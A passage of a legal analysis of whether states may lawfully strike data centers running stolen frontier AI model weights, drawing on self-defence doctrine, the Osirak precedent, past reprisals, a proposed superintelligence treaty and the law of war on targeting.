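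A strike may still meet the legal requirement of necessity if copies of the weights survive. An air force may shoot down bombers approaching its cities even if the enemy can build more. Self-defence is meant to stop a particular attack, and a state doesn't have to show that its response will prevent every later one. If a thief needed 1,000 instances of the model to attack several thousand water and power companies at once, and could not replace the destroyed machines for three months, a strike might be necessary. The victim could use that time to repair the systems the thief had planned to attack. A strike that only gains time is much harder to justify if the victim can't identify the attack it would delay.

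### The Security Council and Osirak

The closest precedent is the UN Security Council's response to Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor. Israel told the Council that it had acted in self-defence. *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. The voting record shows that all 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

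The most important similarity between Israel's attack on Osirak and a strike on a thief's data centers is that both destroy machines because of what their owner might do with them years later. If the Security Council was right that Israel's attack was unlawful, a strike meant only to keep a stolen model from becoming dangerous one day would also be unlawful.

A government defending such a strike could point to differences from Israel's case. The resolution noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that international inspectors were satisfied with its conduct, whereas a state that has stolen a frontier model has no comparable record of openness. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. A victim of the theft that had first demanded inspections and been refused could answer that objection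 better than Israel could, but it would still need to show that an attack was imminent. The Council is also a political body, and it did not say whether a state may ever act against a threat that has not yet become an attack.

Governments have since been less hostile to preventive strikes. The Council did not condemn Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor, and few governments protested. But Israel did not officially admit to the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so other governments had no legal argument to accept or reject.

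The United States has made its claims more openly. In its 2002 national security strategy, it defended acting against threats even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. After it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Critics see these actions as breaches of the law. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, on the war that began in February 2026, accuses the United States of treating the ban on force as optional.

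Repeated violations can change a rule. But when a state breaks a rule and justifies its conduct under an exception within that rule, it confirms the rule, as the Court explained in *Nicaragua*. By calling its strikes on Iran self-defence, the United States accepted that it needed that justification. A new right of prevention would require states to claim it openly and others to accept it, and most states have not done so.

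### Reprisals that other states have tolerated

Some lawyers argue that the ban on reprisals is also weaker in practice than in law. The British lawyer Derek Bowett argued in 1972 that the Security Council was coming to tolerate reprisals it considered reasonable, although they remained formally illegal. The United States bombed Libya in 1986 after an attack on a Berlin nightclub, and fired missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters in 1993 over a plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush. Both strikes looked much like punishment, and the Council condemned neither. In the Libyan case, that was because the United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution condemning the attack, and the General Assembly condemned it instead.

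These cases show that a powerful state can get away with a reprisal, but not that reprisals are lawful. The United States called both strikes self-defence. Both followed violence or a plot to commit it, so tolerance of them is weak evidence of how governments would react to a strike that killed technicians because their employer had stolen model weights.

The United States could also veto any Security Council resolution condemning it for bombing a thief's data centers. But the weak legal case could still lead allies to refuse American aircraft the use of their bases, or to stay out of sanctions afterwards.

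States could also change the law by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would allow "Protective Actions", including limited air strikes, against a state trying to build superintelligence. Strikes would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and the parties would review them for abuse. A state that signed could be said to have consented in advance, which is one of the exceptions Corn and Jensen list. A thief that never signed would not have consented, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter override any conflicting treaty. The proposed treaty concerns what a state builds, so stealing a model would not by itself permit a strike.

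### Data centers as targets in a war

Once two states are fighting, a separate body of law governs what they may attack. It applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. A data center that would be an unlawful target in peacetime could therefore become a lawful one.

Under the test in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (2026), an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A data center that runs military AI will usually qualify, but one that only trained a model before the war will not, unless the military is using the center now or plans to. By the same reasoning, if a data center received stolen weights in March but now runs only a company's payroll, the theft does not make it a lawful target.

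An attacker that doesn't know which data center runs the stolen model may not bomb the most likely ones to find out. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about a building must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said Iran had struck Amazon's sites to "identify the role" they played in supporting its enemies, but Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish that role before striking.

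Just Security argues that backups elsewhere reduce the advantage of destroying a data center but do not remove it. This seems to overstate the advantage of destroying a site that only stores one of 50 copies of a weights file, since the loss would barely affect the enemy. The argument is more convincing for a site that runs the model, because destroying its accelerators removes instances that the enemy was using, even if every copy of the file survives.

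Spare computers can still make that advantage very small. Suppose an army plans its operations with 100 instances of a stolen model, out of 10,000 running in the country's data centers. An enemy destroys a site running 1,000 instances, 20 of which belong to the army. The government replaces those 20 with civilian instances from another site, and the army resumes planning within hours. Civilians end up with 1,000 fewer instances.

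The attacker may not strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with this advantage. Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property count as harm, but inconvenience doesn't. Injuries to people with diabetes whose monitoring service failed could therefore count, while being unable to order a taxi would not.

Lawyers disagree about whether damage to civilian servers counts as civilian harm when the military uses the same building. An international lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) says that under the dominant view, the entire building can become a military objective. The United States and Israel therefore would not count damage to the civilian servers, at least when an attack could not hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it.

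States also disagree about whether digital data is an "object" in the law of war, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. If it is, destroying a bank's only copy of its records counts as civilian damage. But UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the possibility that data in a shared data center could itself be a lawful target. An attacker might then claim the right to destroy a building because it held the stolen weights, but the more copies the enemy had elsewhere, the less civilian harm that claim could justify.
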